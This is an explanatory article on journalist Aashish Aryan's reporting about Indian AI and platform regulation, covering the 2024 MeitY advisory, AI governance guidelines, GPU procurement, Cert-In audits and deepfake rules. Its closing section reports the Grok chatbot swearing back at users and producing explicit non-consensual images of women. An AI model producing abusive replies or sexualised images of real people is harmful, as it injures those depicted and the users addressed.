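# Aashish Aryan's reporting on AI regulation and data protection in India

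## Who is Aashish Aryan, and what rules on AI had India tried by 2024?

Aashish Aryan is an Indian journalist who covers technology policy for Business Standard, an English-language business daily, where he is a senior assistant editor. His subjects include the rules that India's government makes or considers for artificial intelligence, social media platforms and personal data. Most of these rules come from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). He is a reporter, so the opinions in his articles are generally those of the officials, executives and lawyers he quotes.

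Aryan took up his present post in January 2025. By then India had tried twice to regulate AI but had not completed either attempt. In 2023 the government announced a law that would have covered risky AI systems, but no draft followed. In March 2024 MeitY told companies to get its permission before releasing untested AI models, but dropped the demand two weeks later.

### From the courts to technology policy

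Aryan trained as an engineer. The Org's *Aashish Aryan*, a profile on a site that publishes company organisation charts, lists a first degree in computer engineering from Dr M G R Educational and Research Institute and a postgraduate diploma from the Indian Institute of Mass Communication in New Delhi, which he finished in 2014. His biography at his own paper, Business Standard's *Aashish Aryan*, gives the diploma's subject as English journalism. The most junior post on The Org's list is at Cogencis, a financial news service, where he covered business stories from the High Court and quasi-judicial bodies, tribunals that decide disputes much as courts do.

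He was still on that beat in January 2019, the last month for which Business Standard lists articles from his first period at the paper. He reported that the Supreme Court had upheld all of the Insolvency and Bankruptcy Code, India's law for rescuing or winding up failed companies. He also covered the environmental tribunal's order giving Volkswagen a day to pay 1 billion rupees over emissions-cheating devices, and a hearing at which the central bank told the Supreme Court that it did not want cryptocurrencies to spread "like contagion".

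Business Standard's listing then has a six-year gap, from 26 January 2019 to 31 January 2025, and the subject changes after it. The first headline after the gap is about a promise by Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics and IT minister, that India would have its own foundation model (a large general-purpose AI system) in eight to ten months. Another from the same day is about protecting workers from disruption by AI.

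The Org lists two employers for the gap, the Indian Express and the Economic Times. He was a special correspondent at the Economic Times and then deputy head of its technology bureau, if The Org's list runs from newest to oldest. He was writing for the paper by 6 August 2023, when *In data we trust* (Rekhi and Aryan, 2023) explained the data protection bill to its readers, three days after Vaishnaw introduced the bill in Parliament. The available record does not date his years at the Indian Express, but they probably fall between early 2019 and that article.

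He was therefore probably at the Economic Times when MeitY issued its AI advisory in March 2024. Searches by name found no article by him on the advisory or on the proposed Digital India Act, so the history of both has to come from law firms, research institutes and other newsrooms.

### Sourced forecasts

Some of Aryan's policy articles are about government actions that have not happened yet. "Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms" appeared on 4 November 2026, and "Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models in critical sectors" appeared five days later. For articles like these, a journalist learns that the government is likely to do something, usually from officials who won't be named, and publishes before any announcement.

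Reporters like such stories because they can publish them before their competitors. Officials may leak a plan to see how companies react while the ministry can still change it, or to put pressure on a colleague in another department who disagrees. An official may describe a plan correctly and a minister may later drop it, so a failed forecast is not necessarily a reporting error.

A headline that uses "weighs" claims very little, because it is true if officials seriously discussed the change, whatever they did afterwards. "Likely to" predicts an outcome, but without a date it is hard to say when the prediction has failed. Vaishnaw's prediction of eight to ten months is far easier to check, and because he made it on the record as a minister, any error in it would be his and not Aryan's.

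Forecasts make up a small part of his output. Business Standard lists 20 articles under his name between 29 October and 23 November 2026. Two are plainly forecasts of government action. A third, about when a subsidy scheme for electronics components will start taking applications on a rolling basis, may be a forecast or may just report a plan that officials had announced. Eight are based on the views of company executives. One covers a Supreme Court ruling on the insolvency of Videocon, so he still does some reporting on his old beat, and according to his biography he also oversees the paper's legal coverage.

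### Acts, rules, advisories and safe harbour

Readers need to know what kind of instrument the government has in mind to judge a forecast or a government announcement. An Act is a law that Parliament has passed. The Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) is India's main law on online activity, and the government needs a bill and a vote in both houses to change it.

Making a rule is quicker than passing an Act because Parliament does not have to vote first. The IT Act lets the government fill in the details of the law, which the ministry does by publishing rules in the official gazette, a step Indian officials call "notifying" them. The rules are binding as long as they stay within the powers the Act grants. Digital Planet (2023), a research programme at Tufts University, points out that the IT Rules of 2021, which set the duties of online platforms, are delegated legislation of this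 sort.

An advisory is like an official letter in which MeitY tells companies how it reads the law and what it expects of them. According to *India's foray into regulating AI*, an analysis from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advisories "do not constitute binding rules under Indian law", though they give some idea of the government's thinking.

A company could in principle ignore an advisory, but it would risk losing safe harbour, the protection that section 79 of the IT Act gives to an "intermediary". *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India*, a note by the law firm Khaitan & Co, describes an intermediary in simple terms as a business that handles an electronic record, or provides a service relating to it, on behalf of someone else. Telecom operators, cloud hosts, online marketplaces and social networks all qualify.

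Suppose a user posts a defamatory video on a social network. Without section 79, the victim could take legal action against the network as well as the user, and for some kinds of content the police could too. Section 79 shields the network if it did not choose or alter the content itself, takes the video down when a court or a government authority orders it to, and carries out the "due diligence" that the IT Rules prescribe. The Supreme Court narrowed the takedown duty to such orders in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* in 2015, so a complaint from an ordinary user is not enough to trigger it.

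An advisory gets its force from the due diligence condition. MeitY tends to present its advisories as explanations of duties that platforms already have under the IT Rules. If a platform ignores one and a court accepts the ministry's reading, the platform may lose its protection from liability for what its users post. That liability could be much larger than the cost of adding a label or a pop-up. A platform might reasonably take the risk, since courts have enforced the IT Rules unevenly. But the government can put pressure on platforms in other ways, such as blocking content under section 69A of the IT Act, and few large companies will want to fight the ministry over an advisory.

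Safe harbour also fits AI models poorly, because Parliament designed it for companies that carry other people's words. When a chatbot writes a paragraph, no other user has written it, so the company behind the chatbot is arguably the author and not an intermediary. If so, section 79 doesn't protect the company in the first place, and threatening to remove that protection would have no effect. Both of the government's early attempts to regulate AI companies through this law had this problem.

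### The Digital India Act

The more ambitious attempt was a plan to replace the IT Act. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then minister of state (the junior minister) at MeitY, presented the proposed Digital India Act at a public consultation in Bengaluru in March 2023. In his slides, he asked whether intermediaries should have safe harbour at all and proposed defining and regulating "high-risk" AI systems.

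Under Chandrasekhar's approach, the government would regulate AI systems according to the harm they could do to users, and would otherwise leave the technology alone. This appeals to a country that wants an AI industry, because a harmless product faces no new paperwork however advanced it is. But such rules are hard to draft, because somebody has to decide which harms count, how likely they must be, and whether a company has to show that its system is safe before release or the government has to show afterwards that it was not. General-purpose models make this harder, since the same system can write a school essay and give medical advice.

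The government never published a bill, which would have had to settle the questions the presentation left open. More than three years later, the idea of a new law was back at an early stage. In The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026), S Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, says that the ministry had so far used the IT Rules and other existing law to deal with AI, and that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". Krishnan would not say when a law might appear. A month earlier, Vaishnaw had told the news agency PTI that the present IT law dates from well before the rapid rise of AI, much the same argument Chandrasekhar had made for the Digital India Act.

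### The March 2024 advisory

While the bill had still not appeared, MeitY used the quickest tool it had, an advisory. In December 2023 it sent platforms one about deepfakes, asking them to tell users what content the law prohibits. (The law firm JSA dates this advisory to 23 December. IAPP and the news site The Quint, which also gives the file number, date it to the 26th.) A row over Gemini, Google's chatbot, followed in February 2024.

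A user had asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and posted online its answer that some experts had described his policies as fascist. Chandrasekhar said publicly that the answer broke the IT Rules and several provisions of criminal law. Google said that Gemini was not always reliable on political topics and current events. Chandrasekhar replied that being unreliable did not exempt a company from the law. The exchange helps to explain the odd wording of the advisory that followed, and JSA's *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) also links the two.

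On 1 March 2024 MeitY told intermediaries and platforms to seek "explicit permission" before offering "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to users on the "Indian Internet". The demand covered large language models (the kind behind chatbots), other generative AI, and software and algorithms in general. Companies that got permission would still have to label a model's output as possibly wrong, and MeitY suggested a consent pop-up to tell users this before they began. Platforms also had to make sure their systems did not permit bias or discrimination, or threaten the integrity of elections. A general election was due to start the following month. MeitY gave companies 15 days to report what they had done.

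Amber Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, called the advisory a "rushed foray into AI regulation", and its text supports that description. Khaitan & Co noted that neither the IT Act nor the IT Rules explicitly defines "platform", so it was unclear who, beyond intermediaries, had to comply. The word "unreliable" was a worse problem because every large language model makes mistakes, so on a literal reading every one needed permission, including models that had been on the market for more than a year. MeitY set out no application procedure or approval criteria. Commentators also disagreed on who would grant permission. Sinha and *India's nimble AI approach*, from the Institute of South Asian Studies (ISAS) in Singapore, say companies would apply to MeitY, while the news agency ANI says they would apply to "the government of India".

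A more basic objection was that MeitY had no power to ask for any of this. The IT Act lets the government set due diligence requirements for intermediaries that want safe harbour, but it does not set up a licensing system for software, and a ministry cannot create one by letter. Within days of the advisory's release, The Quint's *Is the Govt's AI Advisory an Attempt To Manipulate Information* called its legality doubtful. According to ISAS, foreign technology firms questioned the advisory's purpose and whether it could work.

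The ministers defended the advisory on 4 March. ANI quotes Vaishnaw as saying that companies had released models to the public "without thorough testing" and later apologised. Chandrasekhar said in a post on X that the advisory was aimed at "significant" platforms, that only large ones needed permission, and that startups were exempt. A news bulletin now on Dailymotion reported this clarification almost at once. He also described permission, labels and consent as a kind of insurance for platforms, since consumers could otherwise sue them.

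Vaishnaw had a point, since Google had more or less admitted that Gemini was unreliable on the questions that had caused the trouble. That is a reason to test models or warn users, but it doesn't show that a ministry should approve each model, let alone that the ministry had the legal power to do so. The insurance argument is weaker. A label might help a company in court by showing that it had warned its users, but it is much less clear what a permission from MeitY would do, because the IT Act doesn't mention such permissions and a judge could ignore one.

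The exemption addressed the loudest complaint from Indian founders, but it made the legal position stranger, because a social media post was changing an advisory, which already has less force than a rule. The IT Rules define a "significant social media intermediary" as one with more than five million users in India, but Chandrasekhar did not say whether he was using that threshold. If he was, a well-funded AI company with few Indian users would have been exempt, and so might any AI company that did not run a social network.

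On 15 March, a day before the companies' reports were due, MeitY replaced the advisory with a new one. It dropped the demand for permission but kept the labels, so a company could release an under-tested or unreliable model as long as it told users that the output might be wrong. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* attributes the change to ambiguities in the first version, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, attributes it to sharp criticism; both explanations are probably right.

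In the second advisory, MeitY dropped the requirement for approval before release, which had the weakest basis in law, but kept the part it could plausibly describe as due diligence. Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan's *MeitY advisory*, another law firm's analysis, treats the second advisory as widening the due diligence required of intermediaries, because it spelled out what they had to do when they used or deployed AI tools. The Carnegie Endowment found the advisory still in force in November 2024.

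It is harder to establish who wanted the permission clause. An official suggested to the Carnegie Endowment that the March advisory came from another agency's influence rather than from MeitY itself. That would fit the think tank's account of a government in which MeitY prefers a "light touch" on AI and other factions want more regulation. But an official could be expected to say this about an embarrassing document, and both of MeitY's ministers publicly defended the advisory three days after it came out. The episode is a reason to be cautious about forecasts that rely on one ministry's officials, who may not know what another part of the government is about to ask for.

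No AI law or rule followed that year. In August 2024, the government answered a question in Parliament about AI rules but gave no timeline for them. The cabinet had already approved the IndiaAI Mission in March, the month of the two advisories, with 10,372 crore rupees to fund computing power, datasets and Indian models. MeitY later published AI guidelines (in 2025) and amended the IT Rules to deal with deepfakes.

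The government has since considered requiring platforms to follow its advisories. In August 2026 a government official told the Hindustan Times that MeitY might separately notify a proposed rule on the subject. According to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026), the rule would require intermediaries to comply with the ministry's advisories, clarifications, directions, codes of practice and guidelines, or risk legal action. This too is a forecast, and it rests on one unnamed official. If the rule came into force, a platform could no longer answer a letter like the one of 1 March 2024 by saying that advisories are not binding. It could still argue that the IT Act never gave MeitY the power to license AI models, and that a rule cannot give the ministry more power than the Act does.

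## How has he reported India's AI guidelines, computing programme and approach to AI risk?

On 5 November 2025, twenty months after MeitY dropped its demand that companies get permission for untested models, the government released a gentler set of AI governance guidelines. That evening Business Standard published Aryan's article "Govt to prioritise AI innovation, regulate only when needed: IT secy". In the version printed the next day, Aryan's *Centre's primary focus is to ensure AI innovation* (2025), IT secretary S Krishnan says that "regulation is not the priority today", but also that if a law is needed the government "will not be found wanting". Krishnan came to support a law the following year.

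### The AI governance guidelines

According to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, MeitY appointed a committee in July 2025 to draft the guidelines and told it to draw on existing laws. The committee based them on seven principles, which it called sutras. LatestLY, a news site, lists these as trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. Most of them could appear in any country's AI principles. Only "innovation over restraint" favours one aim over another, and it is close to what Krishnan told reporters.

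MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) groups the committee's recommendations under six headings: infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions. The committee wanted an AI Governance Group to coordinate ministries and regulators, an expert committee to advise the group, and an AI Safety Institute to do research and testing. For companies, the committee relied on voluntary measures and existing laws.

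The guidelines therefore have even less force than an advisory. MeitY can at least present an advisory as its reading of a duty in the IT Rules, whereas much of this document is advice to the government itself. Rahul Matthan, who sat on the committee, describes the text in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* (2025) as recommendations that the government may or may not carry out.

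Officials call the wider policy "techno-legal", meaning that it combines laws with technical tools such as deepfake detectors. The government is paying leading universities to develop these detectors, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). In March 2026 Aryan interviewed Ivana Bartoletti, who leads privacy and AI governance at the IT company Wipro. According to Business Standard's summary, Bartoletti considers soft guidelines and shared responsibility practical for a technology that changes this fast. That may be right, but Wipro sells AI services and so has an interest in soft guidelines.

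The new institutions have been slow to appear. In July 2026, more than eight months after the guidelines came out, a junior minister told Parliament that the safety institute was still "being established", according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026).

### How the IndiaAI Mission works

The government has put far more effort into building AI than into regulating it. The IndiaAI Mission's budget was worth about $1.25 billion when the cabinet approved it. Hindustan Times reported that 44% of this was for computing capacity, meaning access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models.

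Data-centre companies, rather than the government, supply most of the chips. They bid an hourly price for each type of GPU, and the lowest bid, known as L1, becomes the rate that the others must match to take part. Startups, researchers and universities then apply for time on the machines at a subsidised price. In Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), Aryan put the average L1 rate after three rounds at nearly 115 rupees an hour, and the rate for Nvidia's H100, a high-end chip, at about 140. At that rate, running 100 H100s day and night for a month would cost about 1 crore rupees.

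The mission also runs AIKosh, a platform where developers can find Indian datasets. Aryan reported in April 2025 that it would include religious texts, scriptures in local dialects and oral stories. Many Indian languages have little text online, which helps explain these choices. The guidelines' drafters wanted to enlarge such collections, and the law firm AZB & Partners (2025) notes that they suggested incentives for organisations that contribute.

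In March 2025 Aryan reported that the government had received 67 proposals to build AI models. According to Business Standard, 22 were for large language models or multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and 45 were for small models specialised in one field. By June he was writing about the first four startups chosen: Sarvam, Soket, Gnani and Gan AI. The government told Parliament in August 2026 that it was backing 20 models, 12 large and eight small, and that the developers would keep the intellectual property. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) lists some already released, including two from Sarvam with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

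One of Aryan's forecasts about the programme turned out to be wrong. On 5 June 2025 he reported that large IT and AI firms might not get approval to build models, and Business Standard gives MeitY's reason, that such firms could obtain GPUs on their own. But his November 2026 list of companies chosen for the programme included Tech Mahindra, one of India's biggest IT services companies. The same article calls all 12 developers startups, though Tech Mahindra is not one. The forecast was cautious, since the headline said only "may not". MeitY either changed its mind or never held the view as firmly as the officials suggested.

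At the end of January 2025, Vaishnaw promised an Indian foundation model in eight to ten months, which meant by the end of November at the latest. The government unveiled its Indian large language models at a summit in mid-February 2026, about two and a half months late. Smaller Indian models had appeared before then, and a generous reader could count one of those as meeting the promise.

In January 2026, the Economic Survey, the finance ministry's annual review, argued that building large AI models for their own sake was no use to India. Aryan also covered this, in a Business Standard report with a headline about "economic realities, not scale".

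### How many processors does India have?

The mission's GPU total is the easiest of Aryan's subjects to check because he reported several numerical forecasts and the government later published its own counts.

| Date of report | What officials expected | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | 15,000 more GPUs, for a possible total of 33,000 | 34,333 after the second round of bids |
| 30 May 2025 | About 46,000 by 10 June | 38,183 after the third round |
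| 8 January 2026 | Bids for 12,000 to 15,000 Nvidia GPUs | In October 2026, officials still expected 10,000 from the latest round |

The April forecast was only about 4% too low, but the one in Aryan (2025), *India Likely to Possess 46K GPUs in a Fortnight*, was about 20% too high. To raise the total from 34,333 to 46,000, the third round had to add almost 11,700 processors. It added 3,850, about a third of that, according to *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*, from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI). At least 1,000 of those were TPUs, Google's own AI chips, so the resulting total of 38,183 is not strictly a count of GPUs. Aryan attributed the 46,000 figure to government officials, and nothing suggests that he misreported them.

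The forecast was also that the processors would be "in place" by 10 June. But official totals count the processors companies have offered to supply, which can be well above the number running. In the first round, ten companies offered 18,693 GPUs but, according to Hindustan Times, matched the lowest price for only about 14,000. While officials were still evaluating the third round's bids, companies had reportedly installed a little over 17,300, about half of the official total of 34,333 at the time. Jio Platforms and CtrlS, two of the ten first-round winners, had not installed theirs.

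The total had not changed by February 2026, when Vaishnaw spoke of an "existing 38,000" GPUs and promised 20,000 more "in the coming weeks" (Press Information Bureau, 2026). Eight months later, an official told Aryan that the government "will onboard" 10,000 GPUs in its latest round. These may or may not be part of the 20,000, and Aryan's October article gives no new total. But the official described at least some of the expansion as still to come, so "weeks" was too optimistic.

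That article also reported that the government was likely to encourage the winning bidders to sell computing time to customers anywhere in the world because, a senior official said, there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". Less than two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) described Indian AI builders struggling to get chips, memory and power. Both reports could be true, since a startup that needs hundreds of the newest chips linked together has little use for older ones sitting idle in several companies' data centres.

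The usage figures are inconclusive. In late 2025 the mission's portal showed 21,986 processors, about 58% of the total, assigned to AI work. According to the August 2026 reply to Parliament, 237 projects shared 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU hours, which would keep 38,000 processors busy for only about ten days. The two figures almost certainly measure different things, and the hours may leave out the large allocations to the funded model makers.

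Under new terms in the latest round, the government will buy five years of computing time from the winning companies in advance and hand it out as people apply. This protects the companies if demand stays low, but the government will have paid for any hours that nobody uses.

### Reporting AI failures

Aryan has covered two schemes for collecting reports of AI failures. In January 2026 he wrote about a white paper from the office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, the government's chief adviser on science, which proposed a national database of AI incidents. Business Standard says the database would record incidents such as safety failures, bias and security breaches, and that companies, public bodies, researchers and civil society groups could submit reports. Pooling reports is useful because it can show whether a fault found by one hospital or bank also occurs elsewhere. The government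 does not appear to have set up the database.

The other scheme, from the government's cybersecurity agency, Cert-In, looks much stricter. Aryan reported it in *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (Business Standard, 4 November 2026). Under the new guidelines, government bodies and private companies must report any AI-related security incident to the agency within six hours and class every AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk. The class depends on how much harm an incident could do, how far the system makes decisions by itself, how sensitive the data is and whether the damage can be undone. A system that approves loans by itself would presumably rank above one that drafts emails.

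Auditors then examine nine areas, including data quality, bias and whether anyone can explain the system's output. Companies must keep logs for 180 days. A higher class should mean a deeper and more independent audit, but Aryan's article mistakenly describes the audit as deciding the class.

Aryan's article repeatedly uses "must", which makes the guidelines sound more binding than they do in Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026). The Hindustan Times reports that the document does not name the legal provision behind it, the date it takes effect or any penalty. It also reports that small firms get no relief if their systems are high-risk or critical.

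The firm language about the six-hour deadline, though, is largely justified by older law. Cert-In's 2022 directions under section 70B of the IT Act, which its *Advisories* page lists separately from the new guidelines, already require organisations to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours and to keep logs for 180 days. The directions are binding, and ignoring them is an offence. So a company whose chatbot is hacked has a legal duty to report it, regardless of the new guidelines' legal force. Cert-In has not pointed to similar legal backing for the risk classes or the nine-part audit. A company whose hiring software is biased, with no attack involved, probably has nothing to report under the 2022 directions.

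This also helps to explain why ministry sources told reporters in September 2026 that the duty to report AI safety incidents "exists today" (Business Standard, *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications*, 2026). That is true of security incidents, but much less clearly true of the other failures the proposed database was meant to cover.

The people Aryan interviews disagree about how much control AI needs, and their views often match their commercial interests. In June 2025 Wilson White, who runs Google's public policy in the Asia-Pacific region, praised India's approach and warned against overregulating AI at an early stage. His warning is hard to test against India's record, because India had no AI law at the time and had withdrawn its demand for permission before release, the only one that would have slowed Google down. In October 2026 Sanjay Beri, the head of the security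 company Netskope, told Aryan that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) should work under strict controls and that companies should be accountable for what their agents do. Aryan also interviewed Nicolas Miailhe, founder of the think tank The Future Society, about safeguards in March 2026.

### From the AI Impact Summit to a new law

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the latest in a series of international meetings that began in Britain in 2023 with a focus on the dangers of advanced AI. The Indian government chose people, planet and progress as its themes, and discussion was mostly about spreading the technology. On 20 February Aryan reported Vaishnaw's claim that all major countries were ready to sign a declaration. Two days later Business Standard reported that 89 countries had backed wider and more affordable access to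 AI. Companies that build the most advanced models also promised to share findings and to test their models better in more languages.

Aryan's own coverage had the same emphasis. Business Standard lists 11 articles under his name from 19 to 23 February, and several feature executives from OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and HCLTech. None of the headlines or summaries is about the dangers of advanced models.

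The government still saw no need for an AI law. In December 2025 Krishnan had told a business audience that the ministry would use existing laws, such as the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, and avoid a new one unless it was "absolutely necessary", as The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025) reported. "We are a country with many laws", he said. After the Grok scandal in January 2026, experts asked for AI-specific rules, and in June Vaishnaw said a new law was needed.

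By July Krishnan had agreed, moving from "not the priority today" to "probably the time has come" in about eight months. Aryan's November 2025 report accurately described the ministry's view at the time, but it would have been wrong as a prediction for 2026. It is less clear how much has changed in practice. The government has not published a bill, and the September briefing was about pressing on with AI. In November, the only rules that India Briefing's *How Do India's IT Act and DPDP Act Apply to Businesses* (2026) explained to companies were still the IT Act and the data protection law.

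### Indian models for critical sectors

The policy Aryan most recently forecast for AI models would go further than any of the guidelines. In *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (Business Standard, 9 November 2026), he reported that the central government was likely to press for Indian models in critical state-run sectors such as defence and aerospace. One official said this could include asking critical central and state departments to avoid foreign companies' frontier models (the most capable ones) altogether. The government had already asked the defence sector, which is building its own models cut off from outside networks, to look at how it could use the IndiaAI Mission's models.

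The plan is clearly motivated by the risk that a military relying on a foreign model could lose access to it overnight. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5, then its newest model, and Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that India had begun work on AI infrastructure it could control itself. Storing data in India does not remove the risk. Three days after Aryan's article, OpenAI announced that it would process some Indian customers' requests on servers in the country, but Washington could still order OpenAI, as an American company, to switch the service off.

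It would also be easier to carry out than the March 2024 permission scheme. The government needs no new power to decide what its own departments use, and it already requires suppliers on public projects to make a certain share of their product, including software, in India.

The Indian models may not be good enough. An official told Aryan that some had reached up to 80% of the "capacity" of leading frontier models, but did not say on what test, so the figure means very little. Several of the chosen companies are working to release models over the next 12 to 15 months, so some may not arrive until early 2028. Parts of the government also want the foreign systems. In June 2026, Business Standard reported that Cert-In and other central agencies would get limited access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, for cybersecurity work. A complete ban might take that tool away from Cert-In, which handles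 cyberattacks on India.

As of early December, the government has announced no such instruction. The forecast is less than a month old and has no deadline, so it is too early to judge. An order to departments to stop using foreign models would confirm the strong version of it. A letter merely encouraging ministries to consider Indian models would change very little, though "likely to push" would still be correct.

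## How has he covered deepfakes, Grok and the liability of platforms?

MeitY has mostly left AI models to voluntary guidelines, but it has made binding rules for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos and voices made with AI. Aryan covered these rules from the first draft in October 2025 to the final version in February 2026. In the weeks before MeitY finished them, people caused a scandal by using Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, to make sexualised images of women without their consent.

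### The labelling rules

On 22 October 2025 MeitY published draft amendments to the IT Rules, and the headline of Aryan's report described mandatory labels as "coming soon". MeitY had already asked for labels in its March 2024 advisory, but a rule would be binding.

MeitY's draft *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) defined "synthetically generated information" as information created or altered by computer so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". Companies whose tools make such content would have to put a label over at least 10% of the picture, or in the first 10% of an audio clip. Large social networks would have to ask users before each upload whether the material was synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label anything that was. A network that knowingly allowed synthetic content that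 broke these rules would have failed in its due diligence and could lose its safe harbour.

In a report of 23 October, reprinted by Rediff as *AI Rules Put Social Media Under Scanner* (2025), Aryan cited a MeitY official who said that big technology companies had assured the ministry they had the tools to deal with deepfakes. Three weeks later the companies' industry body, the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), called the draft "unimplementable". Both statements could be true, because removing known deepfakes is a much smaller job than checking every upload. Sharma (2025) reported in the Hindustan Times that IAMAI considered it neither technically feasible nor legally sound to check users' declarations on every post. A platform can look for the hidden data that some AI tools embed in a file, but a screenshot often removes it, and the platform must then rely on error-prone detection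 software.

IAMAI also called the definition vague. In Aryan's *AI content norms unimplementable* (2025), it gives the example of a colour-corrected photograph, which looks authentic and misleads nobody but would still need a label. This was a good example because the definition covered alterations made with any "computer resource", including an ordinary photo editor, although Aryan's article describes the draft as covering content made with AI. IAMAI argued that existing law already covered harmful synthetic content, and that labelling technology was not yet reliable enough to require.

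MeitY accepted much of the criticism of the definition but kept the duty to check. The final rules, issued on 10 February 2026, cover only images, audio and video that someone could mistake for a real person or event. SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026 AI and Intermediary Compliance* (2026) lists exceptions for good-faith editing, ordinary documents and changes that improve accessibility. The rules also dropped the 10% requirement, and Dawn's *India tightens grip on social media with new 3-hour takedown rule* (2026) reports that labels now only have to be prominent.

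The final rules are also stricter in that they ban some synthetic content even when it is labelled. Companies that offer AI tools must take reasonable technical steps to stop users from making child abuse material, intimate images of people who have not consented, false documents, and fake depictions of real people or events that could deceive others. The ban on deceptive depictions is hard to apply to satire, because some viewers may think a realistic spoof of a politician is real.

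It is still not always clear what needs a label. *Intermediaries*, a newsletter from the law firm PSA Legal, says that an AI-generated video explaining basic mathematics would need one. But *IT Act & Rules*, a MeitY FAQ, excludes educational material that uses illustrative content, and a cartoon about fractions is unlikely to be mistaken for a real event. In April 2026 MeitY proposed that labels on videos stay visible throughout.

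### What a platform must do, and how fast

In MeitY's example of how an upload might work on a large social network, the user answers yes or no when asked whether the content is AI-generated. Before the post appears, the network checks the answer against the file's metadata and other signs of AI use, and labels the content if it is synthetic.

Once a post is up, the deadline for dealing with it depends on who complains and what about. The February rules shortened all the main deadlines:

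| What the platform receives | Earlier limit | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or a notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain other requests to remove content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| A general complaint from a user | 15 days | 7 days |

If an official sends a platform a notice about a deceptive video at 11 a.m., the platform must remove it by 2 p.m.

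The three-hour limit was not in the October draft, as TelecomLive reported in *Social media firms must remove 'unlawful, hurtful' content within three hours*, so companies had no chance to comment on it during the consultation. It took effect ten days after MeitY announced it.

### The dispute over three hours

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, objected to the three-hour takedown deadline a few days before the rules took effect. In TelecomLive's *Meta calls three-hour takedown deadline unrealistic*, Rob Sherman, Meta's head of AI policy, said the deadline would be "really challenging" but that the company would comply. Aryan reported Sherman's more important point, that companies would struggle to verify requests in time and might remove genuine content by mistake.

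Meta would obviously prefer a longer deadline, though a company of its size should be able to handle the number of requests alone. According to Nation Thailand's *India sets 3-hour deadline for platforms to remove unlawful content*, Meta restricted over 28,000 items in India between January and June 2025 because of government requests, or about 155 a day. Checking whether a notice is genuine and whether the content breaks the law is harder. Akash Karmakar, a technology lawyer quoted in the same article, called removal within three hours "practically impossible".

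The rules also make deletion the safer choice. A platform may lose its safe harbour for ignoring a valid notice, but not for removing content under the rules. A company that is short of time therefore has good reason to delete first, even if the post was lawful.

Vaishnaw responded that platforms must take responsibility for what they host and make their services safer for women and children. Rediff's *More Ministries May Get Online Content Blocking Powers* (2026), a reprint of two of Aryan's articles, quotes him as saying in February, "Platforms must wake up". An official added that speed matters more in India because its large number of internet users makes content more likely to go viral.

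Aryan reported in October 2025 that, from November, only senior officials, such as joint secretaries in ministries and deputy inspectors general of police, could send notices, and that a top-level official would review them every month. These rules offer some protection against careless notices, but the monthly review will usually come long after the post is gone.

The minister's argument is strongest for intimate images, which can do serious harm within hours and are usually easy for a platform to recognise. It is weaker for defamation, which the three-hour limit also covers. Courts can take years to decide whether a statement is defamatory, but an official's notice is enough to trigger the three-hour limit.

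### Grok, from swearing to explicit images

Aryan had been reporting on Grok for almost a year by then. In March 2025 a user who was tired of waiting for an answer swore at the chatbot, and it swore back. Others soon found that it would also swear back in Hindi and other Indian languages. On 20 March Aryan reported that MeitY had asked X's representatives in India about the replies and would check whether the replies broke Indian law.

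In Aryan's *When AI chatbots talk up a storm in India* (2025), a senior official compares Grok to a child who repeats bad language heard from adults, because the chatbot had learned from posts on X. The official also mentions the government's powers under sections 69 and 79 of the IT Act, but does not say which law Grok might have broken. MeitY does not appear to have announced any result from the inquiry.

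The same article explains how training affects a chatbot's answers. Srikanth Velamakanni, co-founder of the AI company Fractal, says a model first learns general patterns from large, varied data, then trains on carefully labelled examples, and finally gets feedback from people or another AI system to correct its errors. Gautam Shroff, a computer scientist, says a company can remove profanity during training or have a second model check each answer, but can do little more.

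The complaints in January 2026, about explicit images created by Grok, were much more serious. MeitY gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Analyzing Regulatory Gaps Revealed by India's Response to the Grok Debacle*. On 7 January Aryan reported that the ministry was unhappy with X's reply, and on 10 January that the government was considering legal action. By the evening of 11 January X had admitted lapses and blocked about 3,500 posts and 600 accounts. On 15 January he reported that X had stopped all users from creating explicit images with Grok.

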